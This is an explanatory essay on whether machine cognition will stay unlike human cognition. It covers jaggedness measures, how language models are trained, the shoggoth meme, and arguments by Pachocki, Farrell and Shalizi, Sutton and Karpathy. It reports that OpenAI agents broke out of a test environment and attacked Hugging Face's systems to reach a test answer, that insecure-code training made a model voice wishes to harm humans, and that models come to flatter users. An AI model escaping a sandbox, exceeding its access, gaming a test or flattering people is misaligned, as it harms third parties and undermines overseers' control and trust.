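# The alien-minds thesis: whether machine cognition will stay unlike human cognition

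## What the thesis claims and how language models are made

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Companies then train it further to act as an assistant, which is how they made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These systems have an odd mix of abilities. On 24 November 2026, three researchers posted a proof that eight smaller copies of any solid shape without dents or hollows can cover it. The proof settles the three-dimensional case of a question Hugo Hadwiger posed in 1957. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Cracks a 69-Year-Old Geometry Puzzle* that a system built around Gemini 4 Carbon had found the core of the argument with little human guidance.

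*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, is a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on each of four attempts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, the model that found the geometry proof, got credit for 80.5% of families, which means it made at least one mistake in about one family in five.

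That score comes from an exam weighted towards questions that models get wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model on a panel of five had missed it. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while the top five models reached 96% to 98%, so those models were more accurate. Their errors still look strange, because a system that can do research mathematics can answer an easy question correctly and then miss a near copy of it.

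The alien-minds thesis offers an explanation. It holds that machine cognition differs from human cognition because of how people make it, and that it will go on differing. The thesis runs together three claims:

- The difference claim: present models do not think as people do.
- The origin claim: they differ because they learned by predicting text, on a particular kind of network, with no evolutionary history and no childhood.
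- The permanence claim: the difference will last.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers on the exam to visual perception. This may be because the models learned mostly from text and never had eyes, as the origin claim would suggest, or because developers put more effort into mathematics and code than into pictures. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) develops a theory of the second kind, in which training has a finite budget and effort that goes into one ability is lost to others unless the abilities share some structure. The exam results fit both explanations. Choosing between them would require changing the training and seeing what happens to the errors.

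The origin claim can be true without the permanence claim being true. A woman who learns English at thirty has an accent because of her history, but a good coach may still rid her of it. The permanence claim could also be true even if the origin claim is false, for instance if customers kept paying for systems with uneven abilities, whatever developers built them from.

### Four things that can be alien

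"Alien" has several meanings in this debate. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alien capabilities, goals, ideas and concepts. A slightly different division works better for testing the thesis: a system's profile of abilities, the way it computes an answer, the concepts it uses, and its motives.

People usually call an alien profile of abilities "jaggedness", meaning that a system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. The word comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

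Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) define a jaggedness index in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they compute how many standard deviations the model scores above or below the human average, capped at three in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of those scores across tasks. A model that beats or trails people by the same margin on every task scores zero. Human abilities are uneven too, but a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth. The index therefore measures how unlike ours a model's profile of abilities is, regardless of how good the model is overall.

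*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), for example, estimates eight abilities for a set of AI systems. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest. Object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, was among the weakest, though babies have some grasp of it before they can talk. The order was much the same across systems, which suggests a common cause but doesn't identify it. *AwarenessBench* (2026) also found uneven abilities. Its best model beat all three human comparison groups on nine cognitive functions, about 69% of those in the test, but models in general did markedly worse at metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and self-awareness than at social or situational awareness.

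Two systems can also reach the same answer by different procedures. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe David Marr's scheme for studying any information-processing system, which separates the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical material it runs on. An abacus and a pocket calculator solve the same problem but differ in procedure and material. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, gives an example using the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote out solved games in a language of 17 symbols (fifteen tiles, a blank and a full stop) and trained a small model to continue such strings. A person can see which tiles are neighbours on the grid, but the model receives sixteen symbols in a row, with nothing to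 mark which tile lies above which, and only has to predict the next symbol.

Alien concepts would be distinctions that a model uses but people have no concept for. Pierucci and colleagues use the term xeno-representation for a pattern of activity inside a model that researchers can locate, switch on and off, and tie to a change in behaviour, but still cannot say what it stands for. Their formal argument is that the possible properties of an idealised internal state outnumber all finite descriptions, so most of these properties must lack a name. That seems right, but the same argument would apply to an idealised brain. Pierucci and colleagues themselves treat it as an empirical question whether trained models contain any xeno-representations.

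People tend to fear the motives of AI. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, even on topics unrelated to code. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give this a much more human explanation than the popular picture of the language model as a "shoggoth", an inscrutable creature wearing a friendly mask. In their account, someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways, and the training pushed the model towards playing such a person. They point out that the broad malice does not appear when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, since writing it on request is not a sign of malice.

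These four need not go together. For example, a model might match people on every task and have ordinary motives, yet compute every answer in a way no brain does.

### How engineers make a language model

The process begins by cutting text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and storing each as a number. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and stores these as 359, 71 and 66291. The model receives these numbers rather than letters, which is one suspected reason models have miscounted the letters in words.

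Next comes pretraining, the first and largest training phase. Engineers fill a network with random parameters (adjustable numbers, many billions of them), run human-written text through it, and change the parameters so as to reduce a single quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, $\theta$ is the set of all the model's parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. As an example with invented probabilities, the text is "dogs chase cats" and each word counts as one token. The model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, "chase" 0.1 after "dogs", and "cats" 0.5 after "dogs chase". The negative natural logarithms are 4.61, 2.30 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 2.53. A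 training step adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the step raises the probability of "cats" to 0.6 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the loss falls to 2.47. Training then continues on more text.

The formula takes account only of what somebody wrote next, not of whether it was true or useful. Some critics conclude that such a system can only memorise patterns. Keller and Eisenmann answer that this conclusion rests on misconceptions about how optimisation works. An example from Marks and colleagues makes this answer plausible by showing that a simple goal can require a complicated method. To reliably continue a text that starts "What is 347 × 28?", whatever sum the writer might have chosen, a model needs something like long multiplication.

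The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. To write, the system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

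A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It will continue any text, such as a recipe or an argument on a web forum, and to do that well it has to model the people in the text. Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author and call the characters it can simulate personas.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Then they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward may come from human raters who mark the outputs they prefer, or from an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. In Marks and colleagues' account, the result is one refined persona, the Assistant, which users talk to.

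Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning in a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing each token. Writing out its reasoning gives it more passes through the layers and a place to store intermediate results. In mid-2023, according to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI saw the first results that convinced it this approach would scale. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed", because developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and then study the result.

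A human mind has a different history at every stage.

| | Human mind | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Natural selection shaped it over an immense span of time, and it builds a brain with drives already in place | None: engineers choose a network design and fill it with random numbers |
| Body | Senses, hands, hunger and pain | None in pretraining: text, and for many models images and sound, arrive as tokens |
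| Childhood | Years of handling things among people who care for the child, with far less language than a model gets | Pretraining on a vast stock of documents, mostly by strangers |
| Lifelong learning | Experience goes on changing the brain until death | Parameters usually stay fixed after post-training, and new facts come in through the text in front of the model |

The differences in this table don't establish the thesis by themselves. Pachocki comes close to inferring it from them, arguing that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default. But that leaves open what people would find if they looked. The documents in the right-hand column were also written by people who had everything in the left-hand one, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy alludes to when he calls language models "ghosts".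 Marks and colleagues accept that the networks are very unlike brains and the training very unlike evolution or human learning, but they still find assistants "shockingly human-like".

### Grades of permanence

How long is "for good"? The permanence claim has at least four versions, and they differ a great deal in strength.

In the strongest version of the thesis, the difference is necessary, so any system that learns by predicting tokens on a transformer will have it, whatever its size or data. In a weaker version, an early design choice fixes the difference, such as the use of tokens instead of letters. Engineers could choose differently, but they would have to start again from pretraining, so the effects persist through every later stage of training. Morris and colleagues make roughly this weaker claim when they call jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and ways of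 scaling.

Economic incentives can preserve a difference between machine and human cognition even when there is no technical obstacle to removing it. Pachocki reports that current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. He also says that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics by focusing on it more, but has not done so because it considers automated AI research more urgent. If such priorities determine what models are good at, models will keep their unusual mix of abilities for as long as the priorities last.

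Some differences hold only for current models. Morris and colleagues give an example using two tests, one of competition mathematics and one of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on the puzzles, which gave it a jaggedness index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the puzzles, up from 41% and above the human average of 64.2%, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tests are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer them only to illustrate the method, but they do show how quickly one large gap can close.

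### What each kind of evidence could establish

Only proofs about what transformers can compute could show that a difference between machine and human cognition is necessary in the strong sense, and each proof holds only for the design it assumes. Experts' statements are much weaker evidence here. They show what well-placed people believe and sometimes why, but an expert can know how a model came about without knowing how its successors will turn out.

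The difference claim is the easiest to test. Researchers can give people and models the same tasks and compare the scores, and the pattern of errors may reveal something about the procedure behind them. Studies of model internals examine procedures and concepts more directly, but comparable human data are hard to get because nobody can record a brain in the same detail.

The best evidence for the origin claim comes from training experiments. A researcher can change one ingredient, such as the data or the reward, hold the rest constant, and see whether the difference disappears. Most of these experiments use small models, which leaves some doubt about whether the results apply to large ones.

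The record of deployed systems is mainly evidence about whether the gaps between machine and human cognition are permanent. If a gap closes, it was not permanent, but a gap that lasts through several generations of models might be necessary, or nobody may yet have had a good enough reason to close it.

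## The shoggoth picture and other claims that AI is an alien mind

The two best-known statements that AI is an alien mind are a drawing that appeared on Twitter in December 2022 and an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist published in September 2026. Many AI researchers adopted the drawing, and the essay's author helps decide how some of the most capable models are made. People who train models see behaviour that outsiders don't, so their reports of surprise are useful evidence. Their views on what kind of thing a model is deserve less weight, because seeing odd behaviour doesn't explain it and because they pick up these views from one another.

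### From Lovecraft to a laptop sticker

Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a horror novella that H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. They are shapeless masses that can grow whatever limbs a job needs. An alien species called the Old Ones bred them as servants, but they eventually turned on their makers. *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a passage in which the shoggoths' will "echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it".

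Goujon and Ricci's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* traces the link with AI to 2015, when a commenter on Reddit asked whether a computer had created a shoggoth. The commenter was describing the look of a leaked image from Google's DeepDream project, a mess of eyes and melted animals. The comparison with a model itself came on 30 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. A Twitter user had written that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and so had modified it to be understandable. Another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with two crude drawings of a creature covered in eyes. One was labelled "GPT-3". The other, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a part of post-training), showed the same creature with a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle.

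On 5 February 2023, @anthrupad posted a more elaborate version that also illustrates the stages of training. The monstrous body stands for pretraining, a human face growing out of it for training on examples of good responses, and the smiley, with the note "cherry on top", for RLHF. Goujon and Ricci describe how people began to use the picture for teaching. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used it to explain the training stages in a thread that drew nearly 700,000 views.

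Kevin Roose introduced the meme to a wider public in The New York Times in May 2023. He had noticed the creature on a sticker on an AI executive's laptop, and the executive called it "the most important meme in A.I.", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023). *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024) quotes TetraspaceWest telling Roose that the drawing represents something that thinks in a way "totally different from the way that humans think". TetraspaceWest added that this didn't necessarily make it evil or sentient, but that its true nature might be unknowable.

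The meme's popularity among AI researchers counts only a little in its favour. Goujon and Ricci studied 1,271 posts linking shoggoths with AI and found that people often used the creature to show that they belonged to a community that read the same forums and worried about the same risks. There were also shoggoth mugs and soft toys. An executive with a shoggoth sticker may have observed something alien in a model, or may just like the joke, so we can't count each repetition of the picture as a separate observation.

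### Three claims in one drawing

The drawing suggests that the base model is strange, that its friendliness is shallow, and that something behind the mask has its own aims. When explaining the drawing to Roose, TetraspaceWest claimed only that the model is strange. O'Toole reads much more into the drawing, describing the creatures as indifferent to human needs and the mask as a way for them to pretend to care.

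Shortly before the meme appeared, the writer Janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that a base model simulates the text it learned from, and that no character in its output is the model's own identity. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* treats this essay as the meme's prehistory. A base model is certainly strange in this respect, since the same system can write as a nun, an internet troll or a tax adviser, and no person is like that. But each of those characters is quite human. According to Goujon and Ricci, the truth that people supposedly couldn't accept was that GPT-3 is a mirror of humanity, which would make it hard to call alien.

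*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* describes a thought experiment in which aliens train a transformer on their own civilisation's internet. Would it think like the aliens or like our language models? If it thought like our models, then the network and the training goal would matter more than the text, and there would be little reason to expect our models to think like humans just because they learned from human writing. Nobody can run this experiment, but researchers can vary the text and the network separately and see which changes the models' errors.

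The argument that AI friendliness is shallow relies on the proportions of anthrupad's drawing, in which the smiley is tiny. Early chatbots did get far more pretraining than post-training, but a short period of training can have a large effect, as it did in the insecure-code experiment. A little training can therefore change a model's character throughout, and a little more can undo the change.

The claim that something with its own aims lies behind the mask is the most frightening, and the shoggoth picture supports it least. In Lambert's summary, post-training might hide a stable agent, select one of many personas, or build a default persona in a system that has no single self. In March 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong asked why anyone assumed there was a real shoggoth rather than masks all the way down. The writer Gwern answered that masks don't compute, so something underneath must be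 doing the acting. That seems right, but something can compute without wanting anything, as a games console does when it runs both the hero and the villain.

Enthusiasts of the meme often treat a chatbot's misbehavior as a glimpse of the alien mind underneath. Farrell and Shalizi (2023) recount in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that a friend in the industry congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth" after an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him it wanted to be "free" and "alive". But robots in human stories have wanted to be free and alive for a century, so if anything, Bing sounded like a stock character from its training text. Experiments on where an assistant's character comes from are much better evidence than anecdotes like this one.

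Lovecraft's own shoggoths are also a poor fit for the idea of a hidden schemer. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, a close reading of the novella, cites a passage in which the shoggoths have no voice of their own and only imitate the voices of their dead masters. The story gives no motive for their revolt, which on this reading was closer to a malfunction than a rebellion.

The mask in the shoggoth drawing may describe people as well as models. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog helped spread the drawing in January 2023, wrote of humans and GPT models, "We're both prediction engines fine-tuned with RLHF" (quoted in Goujon and Ricci). Children also learn manners from other people's approval, and some shy adults describe their social selves as masks.

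### Pachocki's argument from a different origin

Jakub Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* makes the claim more carefully, and he has seen the training runs he writes about. He starts from the idea that developers grow AI more than they design it, by a process unlike the one that made human minds. According to *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a Chinese article about the essay from 华尔街见闻, he concludes that nobody can count on a model to generalize from principles as people do.

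Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. Generalization means applying what one has learned to new cases, and alignment means getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He distinguishes goal alignment, roughly whether the AI tries to do the task in front of it, from value alignment, whether it holds to a set of principles when instructions conflict or the situation is new. As models get smarter, people use them in situations less and less like their training, and the values that training reinforced may not carry over.

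An incident from the summer of 2026 shows what he means. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 华尔街见闻, the agents were after the answer to a test problem, and they followed a rule against tricking people into giving them access while breaking almost every other principle. A decent person who had learned not to trick people into giving them access would understand that breaking in was also wrong.

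Still, many people also follow the letter of a rule and ignore its point. The other failure in 华尔街见闻's account is human too. A model can pick up a generally kind disposition from its pretraining text, but if developers then push it very hard to solve difficult problems, it learns motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. The examples show that values can fail to carry over, but they are weaker evidence that the failures are alien.

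Pachocki argues that because AIs have a different origin from humans, we can't be sure they will behave like us. A different origin removes a reason to expect human-like behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour will be different, let alone that it will stay different. Pachocki does not argue that the difference is permanent, and much of what he writes would make little sense if he believed it was. He wants future AIs to "continue to hold human values", which suggests that present ones hold them to some extent. He also considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor.

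Retellings tend to drop Pachocki's caution. Kahn, in Fortune, summarises the essay as saying that AI is something like an alien lifeform, but in the sentence he quotes, Pachocki says only that "we cannot assume" it follows human principles by default. 华尔街见闻 goes further and describes a mind that humans cannot fully understand. Expert testimony on this subject often reaches the public in this exaggerated form, so it is worth checking what the expert said.

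A Chinese reply, 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), objects to describing AI as "grown". It argues that people choose the loss, the data and the optimiser and decide when training stops, so talk of growth excuses developers from responsibility. It adds that people may still be able to control what they cannot explain. For centuries, dog breeders got roughly the dogs they wanted without knowing about genes, but they also got unwanted hip problems. Choosing the ingredients of training similarly gives people real but partial control over the result. That control also counts against the claim that AI will stay alien, because people can change the ingredients they choose.

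An older essay on the website Edge offers a better argument for permanence, which is that we build AIs "in order that they don't think like us". An AI driver that never gets distracted, for example, is worth paying for because it is unlike a human driver. This gives companies a reason to preserve useful differences, but not a model's mistakes on easy questions.

### The reply that the monster is familiar

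Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, accept that language models are shoggoths. But they object that we have lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy.

Each of these condenses what many people know into something simple enough to use. When a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and a manufacturer on the other side of the world uses less of it without ever hearing about the flood. A tax office does something similar when it reduces a family to a few boxes on a form. This loses a lot of information, and people harmed by a market or a bureaucracy often find it monstrous. A language model condenses the written record in its own way, so *On Shoggothim* (Shalizi, 2023) considers it a recent and still minor member of an old family of monsters.

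Shalizi also notes that markets and states run on human beings, whereas a language model only takes in what human beings have produced. A commenter on Language Log used this difference to object that markets would vanish if humanity did, but the AI that people fear would carry on without us. Another commenter replied that Farrell and Shalizi deny that any such AI is on the way. That is a fair reading of them, but then the comparison with markets can't prove that no such AI is coming.

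Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) made the academic case for this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. Alison Gopnik is a psychologist who studies how children learn. The paper groups large models with writing, print and libraries, as ways for people to use what others have found out. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. People and other animals perceive a changing world, build and revise models of it, and come up with new goals. A language model estimates which words follow which, and making it bigger won't turn it into an agent of that kind. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues claim only that large models are not "primarily" agents, and they allow that an artificial system could in principle do everything a brain does.

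In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" and says they have no beliefs, desires or even the sort of goal a thermostat has. He writes that worrying about them running out of control makes about as much sense as having a nightmare about library catalogues going feral.

### Refutation or change of subject?

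Gopnik and her co-authors agree with most of the alien-minds thesis, which is about how machines process information compared with people. They say that language models work very differently from human minds, that this is because of how they learn, and that scaling up the same design won't remove the difference. Those are versions of the difference claim, the origin claim and a limited permanence claim. They object only to calling the models minds, which rules out calling them alien minds but doesn't contradict those three claims.

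The monster can be familiar and still not think like us. We are used to bureaucracies, but a bureaucracy doesn't think like a clerk. Farrell and Shalizi give a good reason to be less astonished by language models and a good suggestion about where to look for lessons, but the models could still be as unlike us as the thesis holds. Their 2026 restatement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, even allows that some of the simplifications inside a model "may be orthogonal to any human concept", which is very close to what the thesis means by an alien concept.

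Their view does conflict with the idea of a creature behind the mask with its own aims. If it is right, O'Toole's reading of the drawing is wrong, since a catalogue can't pretend to care. But this part of their view has aged worst. Shalizi's case rests on models being fitted to reproduce the distribution of human text, and he grants in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims at a different distribution. Developers now also reward models for reaching goals. Kahn reports that by August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, but many needed nobody. Comparing models to a catalogue doesn't explain how agents can work unattended for hours or break into another company to find an answer.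 Retrieval also doesn't seem a good description of the geometry proof that Gemini 4 Carbon found. None of this shows that the agents have human-like desires or a secret self, but it is hard to describe what they do without mentioning goals.

Shalizi isn't convinced that neural networks, or the way they represent words as lists of numbers, are permanent features of the technology rather than just the first things that worked. He would like to see someone put the same resources into quite different methods for learning the patterns of text. If a system built that way made the same strange mistakes as a transformer, the mistakes would probably come from the text or the task of predicting it rather than from the transformer's design.

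## The argument that language models are ghosts, not animals

Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, goes further than Shalizi and doubts that machines should start from text at all. He thinks they should learn as a squirrel does, by trying things and seeing what happens. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, replied to Sutton by describing language models as ghosts. Both believe that language models learn very differently from animals, but they disagree about whether that is a mistake. Karpathy leaves open whether the difference will last.

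### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Sutton made his case in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Throughout its life, an animal senses, acts and gets a reward or a punishment. For a squirrel, the reward might be nuts. The animal learns what happens when it does things, so it can check its knowledge at any time by doing one of them.

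Sutton uses chess to explain how an agent can learn when rewards come late, as they often do. The player keeps estimating its chance of winning. If taking a bishop raises the estimate from 50% to 60%, the increase serves as an immediate reward for the move. The agent also needs a way to choose actions, a sense of its situation, and a model of what its actions will cause. It learns that model from everything it senses, of which the reward is only a small part.

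Pretraining offers nothing like this. A language model learns to predict what a person wrote next, so Sutton considers it a model of people and not of the world. He says it has no goal either, because its predictions don't affect which token comes next. Nor does it learn from an unexpected reply from a user, since the reply leaves its parameters unchanged. When Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton granted that a system could have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics closer to calculation than to learning how the physical world behaves. His concession about goals matters more now that developers reward models for reaching many other goals.

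Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which many AI researchers revere, argues that over seventy years, methods that make good use of growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. People at AI companies often cite it in favour of language models, which improve as developers add computing power. Sutton is less sure, because the models also absorb human knowledge, which is limited. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, much as AlphaZero, a Go program trained without human games, surpassed AlphaGo, whose training began with them.

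Sutton also insists that no animal learns by supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the exact output the learner should produce. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he argued that this is true even of children in school. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Khurram Javed, his former student, added that he would make a different sound if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does. In pretraining, by contrast, the text contains the exact token the model should have produced.

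### The newborn zebra

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, accepts much of this. Language models depend on human work at every stage, since people write the pretraining text, choose the examples of good responses and tune the mix of tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody has a single algorithm that could learn everything from experience on its own. But he wonders whether one exists, and he doubts the two usual examples, Go and animals. Go is a closed game with fixed rules, "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", so learning it from scratch doesn't show that a machine could learn about the messy world that way.

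A baby zebra can run about and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It couldn't do this if it had to start from nothing and twitch its muscles at random until something worked. Karpathy concludes that evolution has set up its brain in advance through its DNA. He thinks much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing, and most of the rest is fine adjustment of something powerful that was already there. If he is right, a squirrel is not an example of learning from experience alone, because evolution shaped much of its brain before it was born.

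The zebra is good evidence about running in zebras but weaker evidence about people, who take about a year to walk and much longer to learn anything they could write down. Karpathy more or less says so himself in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He says that evolution can build in a skill when the environment is predictable, but that humans have to work things out after birth.

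Artificial networks need a good starting point too. Suppose a question has one right answer, 20 tokens long, and the model is rewarded only for writing it exactly. An untrained network that picks at random from 50,000 tokens has about one chance in $10^{94}$ of success, so reinforcement learning would have no successes to strengthen. A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 will succeed about one time in eight, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$.

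Karpathy ran into this problem in OpenAI's early years, when he worked on an agent meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that the project came far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random rarely earns a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of language models. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can give a network a reasonable starting point by training it on the internet's documents.

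### What kind of thing a ghost is

Karpathy calls the result of this shortcut a ghost. He describes it as an imperfect replica, a statistical distillation of humanity's documents "with some sprinkle on top", meaning the later training. When someone objected that ghosts are scary, he mentioned Casper, the friendly cartoon ghost he had loved as a child.

If a language model is a ghost, it is made of what people left behind, and closer study should find human material at every level, though badly copied and without a body. Someone who thought of the model as a shoggoth, with nothing human under its mask, would instead expect it to look stranger the further they looked beneath its polite behavior.

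Karpathy thinks memory is one thing that separates ghosts from people. He says a model can recite a random sequence after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. He considers our poor memories an advantage, because they force us to look for general patterns. Models have so many facts to fall back on that they may do worse when a problem has no precedent on the internet. He would like to strip out most of the facts and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters, which could reason and would look up the facts it needed.

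His example came from writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small imitation of ChatGPT. Coding agents kept trying to make him use a standard component for keeping several processors in step, although he had deliberately written his own. He blamed their memory of how people normally write such code. Human programmers have habits like this too, but most would stop once he had explained his choice.

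Yet Karpathy repeatedly compares models to people in the same interview. He likens what a model has stored in its parameters to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and the text in front of it to working memory. By Patel's figures for Llama 3, the model's parameters hold about 0.07 bits for each token of its pretraining text, while each token in front of it takes up about 320 kilobytes of temporary storage, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy finds the parallels with people surprising because nobody set out to copy a brain. They suggest that a system with a very different origin can still develop some humanlike features.

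### Selection by customers

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Karpathy turned from how models learn to what people select them for. Natural selection gave animals fear, anger, a drive to protect themselves and, in social species, great skill at dealing with others. Different pressures shape language models. Pretraining favours imitation, and reinforcement learning favours guessing what a task's designer is checking for. Finally, companies show different versions to different groups of users and favour the versions that bring more people back each day.

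He says this last pressure produces a model that "deeply craves an upvote from the average user". "Craves" is best read as a metaphor. If users prefer flattering answers and companies keep the versions users prefer, models will flatter people whether or not they crave anything.

Karpathy also uses selection to explain jaggedness. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and get along with its neighbours, and failing at any of these may kill it, so evolution favours all-round competence. A chatbot that fails at an easy question may, at worst, lose a customer. He offers no measurements for this, but the argument is a reason to expect odd gaps in ability wherever nobody pays to have them removed.

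He thinks the pressure matters more than the difference between transformers and brain tissue, because the pressure determines where a system ends up in the long run. This is his best argument that the difference between models and animals might last, because engineers could replace the transformer and still be selling to the same customers.

But customers also want abilities that animals have. Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or an intern, and said in October 2025 that he wouldn't hire one, partly because it couldn't remember what you told it. A squirrel can keep learning from day to day, and a company that gave its agents this ability could charge for it. Mistakes also do more harm as people trust agents with serious work. Karpathy noted that a single software error can expose the personal data of millions of people. So commercial pressure may favour animal-like memory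 and all-round competence without favouring hunger or a fear of death.

### What Karpathy says about permanence

Karpathy leaves open whether the difference is permanent. He thinks developers could keep tuning ghosts in the direction of animals, in which case the gap comes only from where they started. But he also finds it "quite possible" that ghosts will move further away and "end up permanently different", though still enormously useful. He gives no probability for either outcome, and says he has "double digit percent uncertainty" about his wider views on learning from animals.

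In the interview with Patel later that month, he leaned towards convergence and said that people should make models more animal-like. Humans seem to move some of the day's events into long-term memory during sleep, he said, and models had no equivalent. He also said that new models were getting better at picking out the relevant parts of a very long text. He thought engineers were rediscovering evolution's solutions by another route and would "converge on a similar architecture cognitively". This is compatible with the November essay's emphasis on different pressures, because a future model might remember and pay attention much as we do and still have nothing like our drives.

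By the following spring, Karpathy was less confident that the picture was useful. He had written in *The space of minds* that people with a good idea of what these systems are would predict them better. In a conversation with the investor Stephanie Zhan, posted as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he repeated that models are not animal intelligence and that yelling at them makes no difference. But he didn't know whether the framing had any direct practical power, and he called it a little philosophical. He recommended being suspicious of the systems and trying them out to learn what they can do. The phrase "jagged, alien tools" also appears in the post, but an AI model wrote it when summarising the talk for him.

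His explanation of jaggedness had shifted too. In the 2026 conversation he said much the same as Pachocki, that models get good at what a computer can check and at what the companies care about. Models got much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, he said, because someone at OpenAI had decided to add a large amount of chess data. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, models might still tell him to walk, though he needed to bring the car. They also couldn't simplify code as far as he wanted, but he saw no fundamental obstacle and thought the companies just hadn't done it yet.

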